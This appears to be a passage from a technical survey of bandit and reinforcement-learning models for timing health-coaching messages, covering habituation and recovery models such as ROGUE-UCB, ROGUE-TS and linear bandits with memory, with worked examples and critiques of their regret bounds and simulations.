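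This model can nearly reproduce the rewards of message A. Setting $b=0.60$, $\rho=0.375$ and $\lambda=1.07$ gives a reward of 0.20 straight after a first use, 0.45 after one round of rest and 0.54 after two. But under constant use the predicted reward falls to −0.04, which is impossible for a success rate. So a linear model fitted to a few widely spaced messages can be badly wrong about heavy repetition. The model is still useful for choosing a schedule here, since sending A every third round beats sending it every second or every fourth.

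If all the arms have the same parameters and satiation has no noise, the greedy policy, which picks the arm with the highest immediate reward, is optimal and cycles through the arms. Leqi and colleagues connect this cycling to consumers seeking variety even among similar brands. When the arms differ, the coach has to plan ahead. In a test with five arms and 30 rounds, finding the best full schedule took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of up to 15 rounds took less than two seconds and earned a similar total reward.

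Their learning algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, first uses each arm many times in a row. It then estimates $\rho$ and $\lambda$ by regressing each satiation level on the previous one, and plans with the estimates. Its lookahead regret is of order $\sqrt K\,T^{2/3}$ up to a logarithmic factor. With four messages over a year, the first phase sends each message for about 13 days in a row. HabitLab's static interventions wore off within days, so this phase would give new users a poor first experience of a coach. The algorithm also treats the first response to each arm as that arm's exact base reward. A single yes-or-no response cannot provide this value, although an average over many users could.

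The annoyance term in the advertising model of Darmasubramanian and colleagues is the same kind of fading sum, with $\delta$ as the retention factor. For a fixed number of ads, their scheduling algorithm minimizes the sum of $\delta^{t_i-t_j}$ over all pairs of ads, where $t_i-t_j$ is the time between the two. It computes how many ads to place at the very start and end, finds the time of the next one by binary search, and spaces the rest evenly. For $n+1$ ads, the resulting times are within $2^{-n}$ of optimal. Repeating this for each possible number of ads gives the best total.

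Even spacing is not always best, because an ad in the middle of the period has other ads both before and after it. Take four ads over 30 days with $\delta=0.98$, where a lower pairwise sum is better. Showing them on days 0, 10, 20 and 30 gives a sum of 4.33, while showing two at the start and two at the end gives 4.18. With $\delta=0.7$, even spacing is far better, at 0.09 against 2.00.

Sending two messages at the same moment is implausible advice for a coach, and it follows from the exponential form, which caps the annoyance from any one earlier ad. With $\delta=0.98$, an ad shown a second ago adds 1.00 to the annoyance and one shown ten days ago still adds 0.82, so showing ads close together adds little more. The conclusion that slow-fading annoyance favors clusters with a long gap between them is only as reliable as the assumption of an exponential form.

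### Runs of the same message

In Laforgue and colleagues' last-switch-dependent bandit, an arm's mean reward $\mu_i(\tau)$ depends on how long the arm has been idle or in use. If the arm is idle, $\tau$ is the number of rounds since its last use. If it is in use, $\tau$ is negative and counts the current run, so −3 means three uses in a row. The mean reward cannot rise as a run gets longer, but during a break it may rise, fall or go up and down. Unlike a recovering bandit, this model can represent a tenth consecutive repetition that works less well than the second.

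Its weakness is that one round of rest brings the arm to the same state whether the run lasted two rounds or ten.

Without the restrictions on recharging arms, greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one message always succeeds when rested but has only a 1% chance of success immediately after use, and another never succeeds. A greedy coach always sends the first message, because its chance of success is never zero, and averages about 0.01 successes per message. Alternating the two averages 0.50, because sending the second gives the first time to recover, as sending nothing would.

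Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But repeating a good block of $d$ choices comes close to the best schedule. The average loss per round is at most $(K+2)/d$, or 0.20 for four messages and a 30-day block.

To learn a good block, the algorithm estimates the reward of each arm in each state and picks the block with the highest optimistic total. The first response to a message within a block depends on the previous block, so the algorithm leaves that response out of the estimates. The algorithm's policy regret is of order $KT^{3/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. For four messages over a year, $KT^{3/4}$ is 334 without constants or logarithmic factors, which is close to the largest possible loss.

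### Effects across similar messages

All the models so far treat each message's exposure separately. But a user who has read five appeals to medical experts may also be tired of a message that cites both experts and friends. Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, represent each message by a vector of features $a_t$. The expected reward is

$$r_t=a_t^\top\left(I+\sum_{s=1}^{m}a_{t-s}a_{t-s}^\top\right)^{\gamma}\theta$$

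where $\theta$ holds the user's preferences and $m$ is the number of past rounds that matter. A negative exponent $\gamma$ means that messages wear out, and a positive one that they gain from repetition. If the messages have no features in common, the formula multiplies a message's reward by $(1+n)^\gamma$, where $n$ is its number of uses in the last $m$ rounds.

Suppose messages have two features, expert authority and social comparison, and the user values each at 0.50. A purely expert message is $(1,0)$, a purely social one is $(0,1)$, and a mixed one is $(0.6,0.8)$. With $\gamma=-1$, sending one expert message cuts the reward of the next expert message from 0.50 to 0.25. The mixed message's reward falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and the social message's reward stays at 0.50.

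With a positive exponent, the best message stays the best after each use, so greedy choice is optimal when preferences are known. When preferences must be learned, each early mistake loses reward immediately and also leaves the best message unstrengthened. With a negative exponent, greedy choice can lose a constant amount of reward per round indefinitely.

The learning algorithm chooses whole blocks and ignores the first $m$ responses in each, because they depend on the previous block. Its policy regret is of order $\sqrt d\,(m+1)^{1/2+\max(\gamma,0)}\,T^{3/4}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. The designer must supply $m$ and $\gamma$ or let a master algorithm choose among several candidate pairs. Using a master algorithm weakens the guarantee. If the candidate windows are two and eight days, for example, the benchmark drops to half of the best schedule's reward.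 But in a simulation with a true window of two rounds, a master algorithm that had to choose the window did about as well as one that was given it.

A single exponent also applies to all messages. The model cannot combine planning prompts that gain from repetition with expert appeals that wear out.

Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, remove this restriction by giving the user a hidden state $x_t$:

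$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad r_t=u_t^\top Cx_t+z_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the message's feature vector, $w_t$ and $z_t$ are noise, and the learner knows none of the matrices. Each past message can raise or lower the reward of any later one. If the influence of old messages fades geometrically, the learner can ignore all but the last $m$ messages and again choose in blocks. An earlier method explored at random and then fixed a plan, and its regret against the best fixed schedule was of order $T^{2/3}$. Updating the plan after every block reduces the regret to order $\sqrt T$.

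This model needs many coefficients, $p^2m$ for $p$ features and a memory of $m$ days. With the Fitbit coach's 12 options as separate features and a memory of one week, it has 1,008 coefficients, almost three for each daily response that one user supplies in a year. It is realistic only for a coach that pools data from many users or describes its messages with very few features.

### Messages that need repetition to work

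Agrawal and Tulabandhula (2020), in *Learning by Repetition*, model wear-in and habituation together. Let $n_t$ be the number of times the coach sent the message in the last $N$ rounds. The observed reward is

$$X_t=R_t\quad\text{if }D_t\le n_t\le Z_t,\qquad X_t=0\quad\text{otherwise}$$

where $R_t$ is the message's underlying reward, $D_t$ the number of recent exposures it needs and $Z_t$ the number the user will tolerate. Both limits vary randomly from round to round, so the average response can rise and fall gradually.

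Ordinary bandit algorithms explore by trying each message a few times at scattered points, but a message that needs repetition yields no reward when tried this way. If there is no habituation, an algorithm can solve this by testing each message in one long run, dropping those that are clearly worse, and repeating with longer runs. With this method, wear-in adds a separate term of order $K\sqrt{\mathbb E[D]}\ln T$ to the usual regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$.

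When users habituate, sending the same message many times in a row wears it out. Agrawal and Tulabandhula therefore test messages in pairs, flipping a coin each round to choose which of the two to send. Each message then fills about half of the window. If a message needs at least three exposures in the last ten rounds and the user tolerates up to seven, coin flips keep the count in that range 89% of the time. The method assumes that filling half the window always lets a message wear in without wearing out. Its benchmark is the best pair under the same coin flips, which may perform worse than the best schedule.

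The designer must know $N$, the total number of rounds and the average number of exposures a message needs. The runs are also long. For a year of daily messages that need three exposures on average, the formula for the version without habituation sets the first run at about 90 days per message, so four messages would take up almost the whole year before the algorithm could drop any of them.

### Fitting the models to human responses

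The table lists the benchmark used to evaluate each learning method and what a designer has to supply. All the methods also rely on their model of the response being roughly right.

| Model | Benchmark for the guarantee | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Rotting | Best schedule | Noise level; certainty that rest restores nothing |
| Blocking | 63% of the best schedule | A waiting period for each message |
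| Recovering | Best block of $d$ choices | Noise level, smoothness of the curves, longest relevant rest |
| Rebounding | Best block of $w$ choices | Total number of rounds; base rewards free of noise |
| Last-switch-dependent | Best schedule | Total number of rounds, to set the block length |
| Linear with memory | Best schedule | Window $m$, exponent $\gamma$, total number of rounds |
| Hidden linear state | Best fixed schedule | Memory cutoff, total number of rounds, how fast old effects fade |
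| Priming | Best pair, chosen by coin flips | Window $N$, average exposures needed, total number of rounds |

The advertising model is not in the table because it plans with known parameters and does no learning.

The priming model can produce the rise and fall in agreement that Cacioppo and Petty observed. The advertising model can too, if its term for the number of past exposures rises steeply at first. The rotting and rebounding models cannot, because their rewards start at the maximum. The linear model with a positive exponent suits repeated rehearsal of one plan, if the coach treats each plan as a separate message. If users tire of the coach as a whole, the linear models can represent this with a feature shared by all messages and an option to send nothing.

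The declines in HeartSteps and HabitLab fit several models equally well. The advantage of rotation in HabitLab could reflect recovery, but the rotting model also predicts an advantage. Rotating among several interventions uses each one less often, so users see more of the early, effective exposures even if rest restores nothing. A coach can reuse old interventions at the right intervals if they recover, but will eventually need new material if they only wear out.

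A trial that stopped an intervention and restarted it after breaks of different lengths could show which explanation is right. It would also provide estimates of the waiting period for a blocking bandit and, for a recovering bandit, the length of rest beyond which more rest no longer changes the expected reward.

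## The ROGUE model of habituation and recovery

A recovering bandit doesn't account for how many times in a row the coach sent a message, and a rebounding bandit can predict success rates below zero. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model that avoids both problems, called ROGUE for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". Daily exercise messages were one of its intended uses. Each message has a hidden state that typically falls with use and rises with rest, and that stays within fixed limits, but the designer must know in advance how fast the state changes.

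### A hidden state for each message

Write $x_t$ for a message's state in round $t$, and let $\pi_t$ be 1 if the coach sends the message in that round and 0 otherwise. The state then follows

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}\,(A x_t+B\pi_t+K)$$

The coefficient $A$ sets how much of the current state carries over, $B$ is the effect of a send, and $K$ is the recovery in each round. (These coefficients are unrelated to messages A and B in the two-message example.) The projection, proj, replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. The state can have several components, but in the simulations it is a single number between 0 and 1.

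The expected response depends on this state and on a constant $\theta$, the part of the message's appeal that repetition doesn't change. For yes-or-no responses, one version uses the logistic function:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\theta+\beta x_t)}}$$

The designer also supplies the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In their first simulation, Mintz and colleagues gave action 0 the coefficients $A=0.6$, $B=-1.0$ and $K=0.5$. Its other parameters make $\alpha\theta+\beta x_t$ in the exponent equal to $0.2+0.6x_t$. The table shows this action over one send and three rounds of rest.

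| Situation | State | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rested | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Straight after a send | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| After one round of rest | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds of rest | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| After three rounds of rest | 1.00 | 0.69 |

A second send in a row would take the state from 0.10 to −0.44, which the projection raises to 0. The chance of success is then 0.55, and full recovery takes four rounds, compared with three after a single send. Further sends in a row keep the state at 0, so the state after ten is the same as after two.

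Because its state has upper and lower limits, ROGUE can also reproduce message A from the two-message example exactly, which the rebounding model could not. With $A=0.6$, $B=-1.225$ and $K=0.625$, the state is 0 after a send, 0.625 after one round of rest and 1 after two. If the chance of success is $0.20+0.40x_t$, the chances in these states are 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60.

With a positive $B$, the state rises with use, which suits a planning prompt that becomes more effective with rehearsal. A state consisting of a single number cannot represent wear-in followed by habituation, but a state with two components could, if one component rose quickly and the other built up fatigue more slowly. Each message's state depends only on that message's use, so the model cannot represent a user who tires of the coach as a whole.

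### Fitting the model and choosing a message

The coach has to estimate two things for each message: $\theta$ and the starting state $x_0$. Any guess at these, combined with the record of when the coach sent the message, determines the state at every later send and therefore the expected response. Maximum likelihood chooses the guess that makes the observed responses $r_t$ most probable:

$$(\hat\theta,\hat x_0)=\arg\min_{\theta,x_0}\Big\{-\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\log p(r_t\mid\theta,x_t)\Big\}$$

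Here $\mathcal T$ is the set of rounds in which the coach sent the message, and each $x_t$ follows from $x_0$ through the update rule.

Suppose action 0 succeeded when fully rested and failed when the coach repeated it in the next round. This record has a probability of 0.313 if $\theta$ is 0 and 0.283 if $\theta$ is 1, so it favors the lower value by a factor of 1.11. If the action had also been fully rested when it failed, the factor would be 1.16. A failure right after the action was last sent counts less against it because the model predicts a weaker response to a repeated action.

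The effect of the starting state soon disappears. After four rounds of rest, action 0 has a state of 1 whatever state it started in. The coach then has only one unknown to estimate per message, and every response helps, no matter how long the message had rested.

The learning algorithm, ROGUE-UCB, begins by trying every message once. In each later round it fits $\theta$ and $x_0$ for each message, then considers all other pairs of values that are compatible with the record. A pair counts as compatible if its predictions are close enough to those of the fitted pair. For yes-or-no responses, the condition is

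$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\mathrm{kl}(p_t,\hat p_t)\le c_t\sqrt{\frac{4\ln t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the coach has sent the message, $p_t$ and $\hat p_t$ are the two predicted success rates, kl is the divergence used in the GLR test, and $c_t$ comes from the theory. The algorithm projects each compatible pair forward to the current round and takes the highest predicted reward as the message's upper confidence bound. It then sends the message with the highest bound.

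A rested message's bound therefore rises at its modeled recovery rate, not at a rate set by a forgetting factor or window.

### The logarithmic regret bound

Mintz and colleagues proved that the expected regret of ROGUE-UCB is at most

$$C\sum_a\left(\frac{4c^2\ln T}{\delta_a^2}+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)$$

where $C$ caps the loss from one wrong choice, $c$ is a constant related to $c_t$, and the sum runs over the messages. The quantity $\delta_a$ measures how easily the data can separate message $a$ from the others. To calculate it, take the smallest nonzero gap in any round between the expected reward of $a$ and that of another message. Then $\delta_a$ is the smallest average divergence between two sets of parameters whose predictions differ by at least half that gap.

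The proof divides wrong choices into two kinds. Some occur because the true parameters fall outside the compatible set, and there are at most $\pi^2/3$ (about 3.3) of these per message over the whole run. The others occur because the compatible set is still wide enough to make a weaker message look best, which is no longer possible after about $4c^2\ln T/\delta_a^2$ sends.

The bound grows logarithmically only if $\delta_a$ stays above some positive number as the run gets longer. Mintz and colleagues report that this holds for many parameter values, including suitable versions of the two models they simulated. The theorem also requires that the state update doesn't amplify differences between states, and that responses are independent given the states. Above all, the coefficients $A$, $B$ and $K$ must be correct, with no outside drift.

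### Whether the benchmark plans ahead

Mintz and colleagues define the optimal policy as the one with the highest total expected reward, which suggests a benchmark that plans the whole schedule, but their proof uses a weaker one. The proof counts a loss only in rounds where the algorithm and the benchmark choose different messages, and it assumes that the benchmark's choice has the highest expected reward at that moment, given the states the algorithm's own choices have produced. The theorem therefore bounds dynamic regret, not policy regret. ROGUE-UCB also chooses by the next reward alone, so it never holds back a message to let the message's effect recover further.

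In the first simulation, the success probability of the second action (numbered 1) depends less on its state than that of the first action. It is 0.69 when the action is fully rested and 0.62 right after a send. The table gives long-run success rates calculated from both actions' parameters.

| Rule | Long-run success rate |
|---|---|
| Always action 0 | 0.550 |
| Always action 1 | 0.620 |
| Random choice | 0.623 |
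| Best action of the moment | 0.639 |
| Action 0 once, then action 1 twice | 0.646 |

Choosing the best action at each moment leads to alternation. The schedule in the last row would earn about 150 more successes over 20,000 choices, but the regret in the theorem doesn't include this loss. More data would not help ROGUE-UCB find the better schedule. In the two-message example, it would also learn to alternate A and B and miss the better cycle A, B, B.

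With the same parameters, the bound can be very large. During the alternation, action 0 is chosen again when its chance of success is 0.6225, against 0.6201 for action 1. Because this gap is so small, $4\ln T/\delta_a^2$ is over a trillion for 20,000 choices. Mistaking one action for the other at that point lowers the chance of success by only 0.0024, but the bound treats every mistake as if it caused the maximum loss. The bound describes how regret grows in extremely long runs and gives no useful guarantee for this one.

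In *Non-stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics and Knapsack Constraints*, He and Mintz (2024) set out to compare their algorithm with the best policy overall. They add limited resources to ROGUE, so each choice uses up a random amount of one or more budgets. A coach's budget might be the number of notifications a user will put up with. Because the full planning problem is hard, their algorithm solves a small linear program in each round to find the best mix of actions for that round alone. They report regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$ and, in simulations, 13% more total reward on average than existing methods.

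The theorem's proof relies on a claim that the best plan for $T$ rounds earns at most a constant more than $T$ times the best first-round reward. This is false for the two-message example. Right after A is sent, the best immediate choice is B, at 0.40, but repeating A, B, B earns 0.467 per round, so the difference grows with $T$. The proof assumes that the state update brings all states closer together by a fixed factor yet still reaches every possible state, which is impossible on a bounded set with more than one state. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that choosing round by round is nearly as good as planning.

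### Two simulations

Mintz and colleagues used a tuned version of ROGUE-UCB in both of their simulations because the original's uncertainty bonus is too conservative in practice. The tuned version has no proven regret bound.

The first simulation used the two actions above, with 20,000 choices and 30 repeats. The regret of tuned ROGUE-UCB grew about logarithmically, while that of every other method grew in proportion to the number of choices. UCB1 settled on one action. EXP3.S did about as well as random choice, and discounted and sliding-window UCB did worse. Mintz and colleagues point out that discounted and sliding-window UCB assume infrequent changes that don't depend on the learner. Parameter settings may also have contributed to the gap. UCB1 had a tuned bonus too, but the three methods for changing rewards ran with their theoretical parameters, which often lead to too much exploration.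 Even perfect greedy choice beats random choice by less than two percentage points in this simulation.

The second simulation was based on a trial of a five-month weight-loss program for 61 adults at risk of type 2 diabetes. The 30 people in the treatment group received an app, an activity tracker and clinic visits, while the other 31 received only the tracker. Each day the app sent a message from one of five categories: confidence, motivation, knowledge, reinforcement of good behavior, and social support.

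Mintz and colleagues fitted a ROGUE model to the messages and daily step counts of each participant in the treatment group with usable data. In the model, the expected step count depended on the state of the message category sent that day. They then used the fitted models to simulate responses to new sequences of messages, with ten runs of 1,000 daily choices for each participant and algorithm. ROGUE-UCB averaged about 1,000 more steps a day than the next best algorithm, or roughly an extra half mile of walking. Only ROGUE-UCB and discounted UCB beat random choice.

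The extra steps were simulated. The fitted model generated the responses, and ROGUE-UCB used the same model's dynamics to predict them. The result shows how much a coach could gain from knowing how its users habituate and recover if the model describes them correctly, but it is not evidence that the model does.

The trial data are also a weak basis for the model. All participants received the same message on the same day, so the data cannot separate a category's effect from anything else that changed during the program. Everyone in the treatment group got a message every day, so the effect of a message cannot be measured against days without one. The simulation covers almost three years, but the trial lasted five months.

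### ROGUE-TS

The data so far fully determine which message ROGUE-UCB chooses. This is a drawback in a micro-randomized trial, where researchers need each message to have a known chance of being sent. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ROGUE-TS, a version of Thompson sampling for the same model.

ROGUE-TS keeps a probability distribution over each message's $\theta$ and current state. In each round it draws one pair of values per message, calculates the predicted reward for each pair, and sends the message with the highest prediction. It then uses the response to correct the distribution for the message it sent. Finally, it moves the distributions for all messages forward one round with the update rule, so the estimated states of the messages it didn't send recover as the model predicts.

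If the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, a Kalman filter performs both steps exactly. After each response, the filter closes a fraction of the gap between the prediction and the observed value. That fraction is the prediction variance divided by the sum of the prediction variance and the noise variance. For example, if the prediction variance is 0.04 and the noise variance is 1, a single response closes about 4% of the gap.

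Li and colleagues proved that regret is at most of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is weaker than the logarithmic one for ROGUE-UCB, but it doesn't depend on a minimum gap between messages. It applies to regret averaged over the starting beliefs, so it assumes that these beliefs are sound. Regret is again measured against always choosing the best message at that moment.

They then ran simulations based on two health datasets, comparing ROGUE-TS with ROGUE-UCB, ordinary Thompson sampling and REXP3, which they describe as an exponential-weighting method:

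| | Workplace sitting | Bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Micro-randomized trial in a workplace | Six-week mood diary of 43 people |
| Options | No message, prompt to stand, prompt to move | Prompts on openness, awareness or engagement |
| Reward | Reduction in sitting over the next half hour | Reduction in depressive symptoms |
| Choices per run | 1,000 | 600 |

In the workplace simulation, ROGUE-TS gained nearly a minute of standing per half hour over what Li and colleagues call the next best algorithm. That algorithm is presumably one of the methods that ignore habituation, because they also write that ROGUE-TS learned more slowly than ROGUE-UCB and only approached that method's regret by the end. In the bipolar simulation, both ROGUE methods clearly beat the other two. As in the earlier work, models fitted to the data generated all of the responses. The participants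 in the mood diary study had only recorded their symptoms, so their data may be weak evidence of how people respond to the prompts.

### Probability clipping and statistical power

A coach that learns well soon stops sending messages that seem weak, so researchers may have too few responses after the trial to test whether those messages work. Li and colleagues address this by clipping the probabilities so that each option has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in every round. The algorithm uses the nearest set of probabilities that meets this requirement. For example, with a minimum of 0.10, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for three messages become 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10.

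The minimum comes from a power calculation. Suppose the trial has $N$ people with $T$ decisions each, and compares every message with a baseline of sending nothing. Then the formula is

$$p_{\min}=\frac1T\left(\frac{1+|A|}{1-|A|}+\frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{N\Delta^2}\right)$$

for $|A|$ below 1. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in reward that the trial should detect. The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on the acceptable rates of false positives and missed effects, adjusted for the number of comparisons. The first term in the brackets is the cost of not knowing each person's starting state, which is harder to separate from the message's lasting effect when states change slowly.

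This example assumes 15 people, 90 decisions per person, three options, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, with $\sigma=1.5$ and $\Delta=1$. If $A$ is 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 6.2 and the minimum probability is 7%. If $A$ is 0.9, the expression equals 22.2 and the minimum is 25%, so the best message can be chosen at most about half the time.

The expression in brackets is the number of times each person should expect to receive each message. A longer trial spreads these messages over more decisions, so the minimum probability falls. Li and colleagues also expect the loss from clipping to vanish as more people join, but more participants reduce only the second term. With $A$ at 0.9, the first term alone requires sending each person each message 19 times, however many people take part. The formula describes the worst case, and Li and colleagues suggest a trial of riskier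 messages could use a lower minimum.

The tests of clipping used artificial data and the workplace model, but not the bipolar data. In 1,000 artificial trials with 15 participants, the clipped versions of ROGUE-UCB and ROGUE-TS had power above 0.9. The unclipped versions had lower regret but missed this target, and random choice had the highest power and the highest regret. The workplace simulation, with 210 decisions per person, gave the same pattern.

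The power calculation concerns $\theta$, the effect that remains after the model has accounted for habituation. This can differ from the effect people experience. A message with a high $\theta$ might still do worse than silence if the coach sends it every day. To decide how often to send it, the researchers would also need to know how the message's state responds to use, which the test takes as given. Forced sends also add to habituation, and this matters more when the minimum is 25% than when it is 7%.

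### When the assumed dynamics are wrong

In all of these simulations, the ROGUE algorithms used a model of the correct form. If the assumed recovery speed is wrong, they can misclassify a message as weak when repetition has only temporarily reduced its effect.

Suppose message A's chance of success is 0.20 right after a send and rises by 0.04 per day of rest, reaching 0.60 after ten days, but in the coach's model it recovers fully in one day. Message B's chance of success is always 0.40. For simplicity, we again replace each response with its chance of success and leave out the uncertainty bonus. The coach sends A fully rested and records 0.60. It sends B the next day, then A again, and records 0.24. Under its model, A was fully rested both times, so it estimates A's rested rate as the average, 0.42, which is still above B's. After another day of rest, it sends A again and records another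 0.24. The estimate falls to 0.36, below B's rate, so the coach sends only B from then on.

Ten days later A is back to 0.60, but the coach's estimate hasn't changed because its model treated A as fully recovered after the first day. Sending A every eleventh day would produce about seven more successes a year than always sending B. An uncertainty bonus would eventually lead the coach to try A again. That trial would score 0.60 and raise the estimate to 0.42, and the coach would then repeat the same mistake.

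The update rule in ROGUE-TS contains no randomness, so the algorithm's uncertainty about the state of an unused message shrinks while the message rests. With $A=0.6$, the variance of the state falls by 64% in each round without new data. If the rule is wrong, the variance shrinks around a false estimate. The designer could add noise to the update to keep the uncertainty from vanishing, but Li and colleagues' regret bound doesn't cover that version.

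Drift unrelated to the messages causes a similar error. If people walk less in winter, a ROGUE model can only fit the decline through the messages' states or $\theta$. It weights summer responses the same as recent ones, so it adapts slowly when the days get longer again.

To check the dynamics, a designer can group responses by the length of the preceding rest and compare each group with the model's predictions. In the example, A would do worse than predicted after one day of rest and better after ten. But the coach stops sending A before it can collect the ten-day responses, so this check requires sending some messages at deliberately varied intervals, ideally in a pilot study.

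### Learning the dynamics in blocks

Another option is to learn the dynamics along with everything else. The hidden-state model of Hwang and colleagues allows this, and the learner doesn't even have to estimate the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ separately. If $u_t$ is the feature vector of the message sent in round $t$, the expected reward is

$$\sum_{s\ge1}u_t^\top G_s\,u_{t-s},\qquad G_s=CA^{s-1}B$$

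Each matrix $G_s$ describes how a message sent $s$ rounds ago changes the reward of today's message. If every message is its own feature, one entry of $G_3$ might be the effect of Monday's expert appeal on the reward of Thursday's planning prompt. Since the reward is linear in these entries, the learner can estimate them by regressing rewards on pairs of past and present messages.

Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025) introduced the model and the first algorithm for it in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*. The algorithm chooses actions at random for the first $H$ of $T$ rounds, estimates the matrices, and then commits to a plan that later responses do not change. The random phase adds up to about $H$ to the regret, and the estimation error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt H$, adds about $T/\sqrt H$. These two terms are equal when $H$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which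 gives regret of the same order. For a year of daily messages, that means 51 random days, ignoring constants.

Hwang and colleagues' method instead revises the plan after every block. Each block starts with $m$ warm-up messages, whose responses the learner ignores because they depend partly on the previous block, followed by $L$ messages whose responses it uses. The benchmark is the best fixed schedule for the whole run, which accounts for each message's effect on later responses, so the method can learn to withhold a message for longer than ROGUE-UCB would.

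The theory's recommended memory $m$ depends on how slowly effects fade. For a year of daily messages, it is about six days if 60% of an effect carries over from one day to the next, and 58 days if 95% does. With four messages as separate features and the six-day memory, there are 96 coefficients to learn. The recommended formula for $L$ then gives a negative number, so the guarantee of order $\sqrt T$ wouldn't apply until about 24,000 messages.

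The method also needs to find the best block exactly, and Choi and colleagues showed that the corresponding problem for a full schedule is NP-hard. Four messages can fill a 14-day block in 268 million ways. In practice, a designer would have to use an approximate search, which the regret bound doesn't cover.

In two artificial problems with three features, Hwang and colleagues' method earned more reward than the explore-then-commit method. Its lead grew over time in the problem where effects faded slowly, at 5% per round. They used a memory of only eight rounds in that problem, even though about two-thirds of the slowest-fading effect still remained after eight rounds. A memory shorter than the length recommended in theory may therefore be good enough.

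Unlike ROGUE, this model has no limits on the state, so the effects of past messages add up. With a constant feature for its base appeal, message A would have a success rate of 0.60, minus 0.40 if the coach also sent it in the previous round and minus 0.15 if the coach sent it in the round before that. The model gives the right rates for alternating A and B and for the cycle A, B, B, but it predicts 0.05 for sending A every round, when the true rate is 0.20. This error would not stop a coach from finding the best schedule in this example, but it could if the best schedule used a message heavily.

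## Reinforcement learning when state transitions drift

A ROGUE model tracks how much each message's effect has faded or recovered. A Markov decision process can instead track the user's state, such as confidence or motivation, and choose messages partly for their effect on it. The smoking-cessation coach of Albers and colleagues works this way. It learned from users' first encounters with it, and its designers assumed the model's probabilities would not change afterward.

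### Planning with eight states

In *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022) tested the coach with more than 500 daily smokers over five sessions, usually two to five days apart. In each session, the coach assigned a new activity to prepare for quitting, such as ranking one's reasons to stop. Its strategies included expert appeals, commitment appeals, if-then plans, citing what similar people would say, and using no persuasion. In the next session, users rated their effort on the activity from 0 to 10. The reward rescales this rating so that 0 becomes −1, the average effort becomes 0, and 10 becomes 1.

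In each session, the coach also asked the user ten questions about their state, such as whether they thought they could do the activity. To reduce the data needed, Albers and colleagues kept the three questions whose answers most affected the expected rewards, and recorded only whether each answer was at least average. This gives $2^3=8$ states and, with five strategies, 40 state-action pairs.

For each pair, the coach can calculate a Q-value, which is the expected reward now plus the discounted rewards from choosing well afterward:

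$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the average reward of strategy $a$ in state $s$, $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The coach starts with all Q-values at zero and recalculates them until they stop changing. A message about where to buy running shoes could have a high Q-value even if it leads to no exercise this week, because a user who owns them is easier to persuade next week.

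In sessions 1 and 2, the coach chose strategies at random. Albers and colleagues then randomly assigned users to one of four algorithm levels, each adding one element to the last. Level 1 sent everyone the strategy with the highest average reward, which was commitment. Level 2 chose the strategy with the highest average reward in the user's current state, and level 3 chose the one with the highest Q-value. Level 4 also used Q-values, but gave more weight to data from people with a similar personality and a similar readiness to exercise. The table shows the mean effort on the activities from each session.

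| Algorithm level | Session 1 (random) | Session 2 (random) | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Best average | 5.55 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.59 |
| 2: Best average in state | 5.54 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.46 |
| 3: Best Q-value | 5.48 | 5.40 | 5.32 | 5.88 |
| 4: Similarity-weighted Q-value | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.29 | 5.11 |

Effort barely changed when the algorithms took over. A Bayesian analysis gave a 39% probability that more complex levels produced a larger increase. The estimated difference between levels 1 and 4 was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.33. Level 3 did improve by 0.56 points between sessions 3 and 4, and the probability that complexity helped over that interval was 70%. The probability that complexity improved users' ratings of how much the sessions had motivated them was 67%.

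The largest change from session 1 to session 4 was 0.40 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. The trial had a 78% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a benefit this small. Among users who found the activities interesting and relevant, the probability that complexity helped between sessions 3 and 4 was 96%. But this result was exploratory, and users rated the activities after the last session, when the coach could already have influenced their opinion.

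The level 1 group also provides some evidence on repetition, since these users received a commitment appeal in both sessions 3 and 4 and their average effort did not fall. But two appeals a few days apart might still be in the wear-in phase, and the trial had no comparison group to separate the effect of repetition from other changes.

### The simulated gap between policies

In their 2023 paper, Albers and colleagues analyzed all 2,366 transitions from 671 people, using three partly different questions to define the state: whether users wanted to do the activity, felt they needed to, and had something to remind them of it. The average reward was −0.52 for users below average on all three and 0.25 for users at or above average on all three. Users in the latter state had an 80% chance of staying there if the coach followed the best policy.

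After 100 simulated persuasive attempts per user, the average reward was 0.17 under the best policy, 0.02 under a policy that used all strategies equally, and −0.13 under the worst. The gap of 0.15 between the best policy and the equal-use policy corresponds to about 0.7 or 0.8 points on the effort scale.

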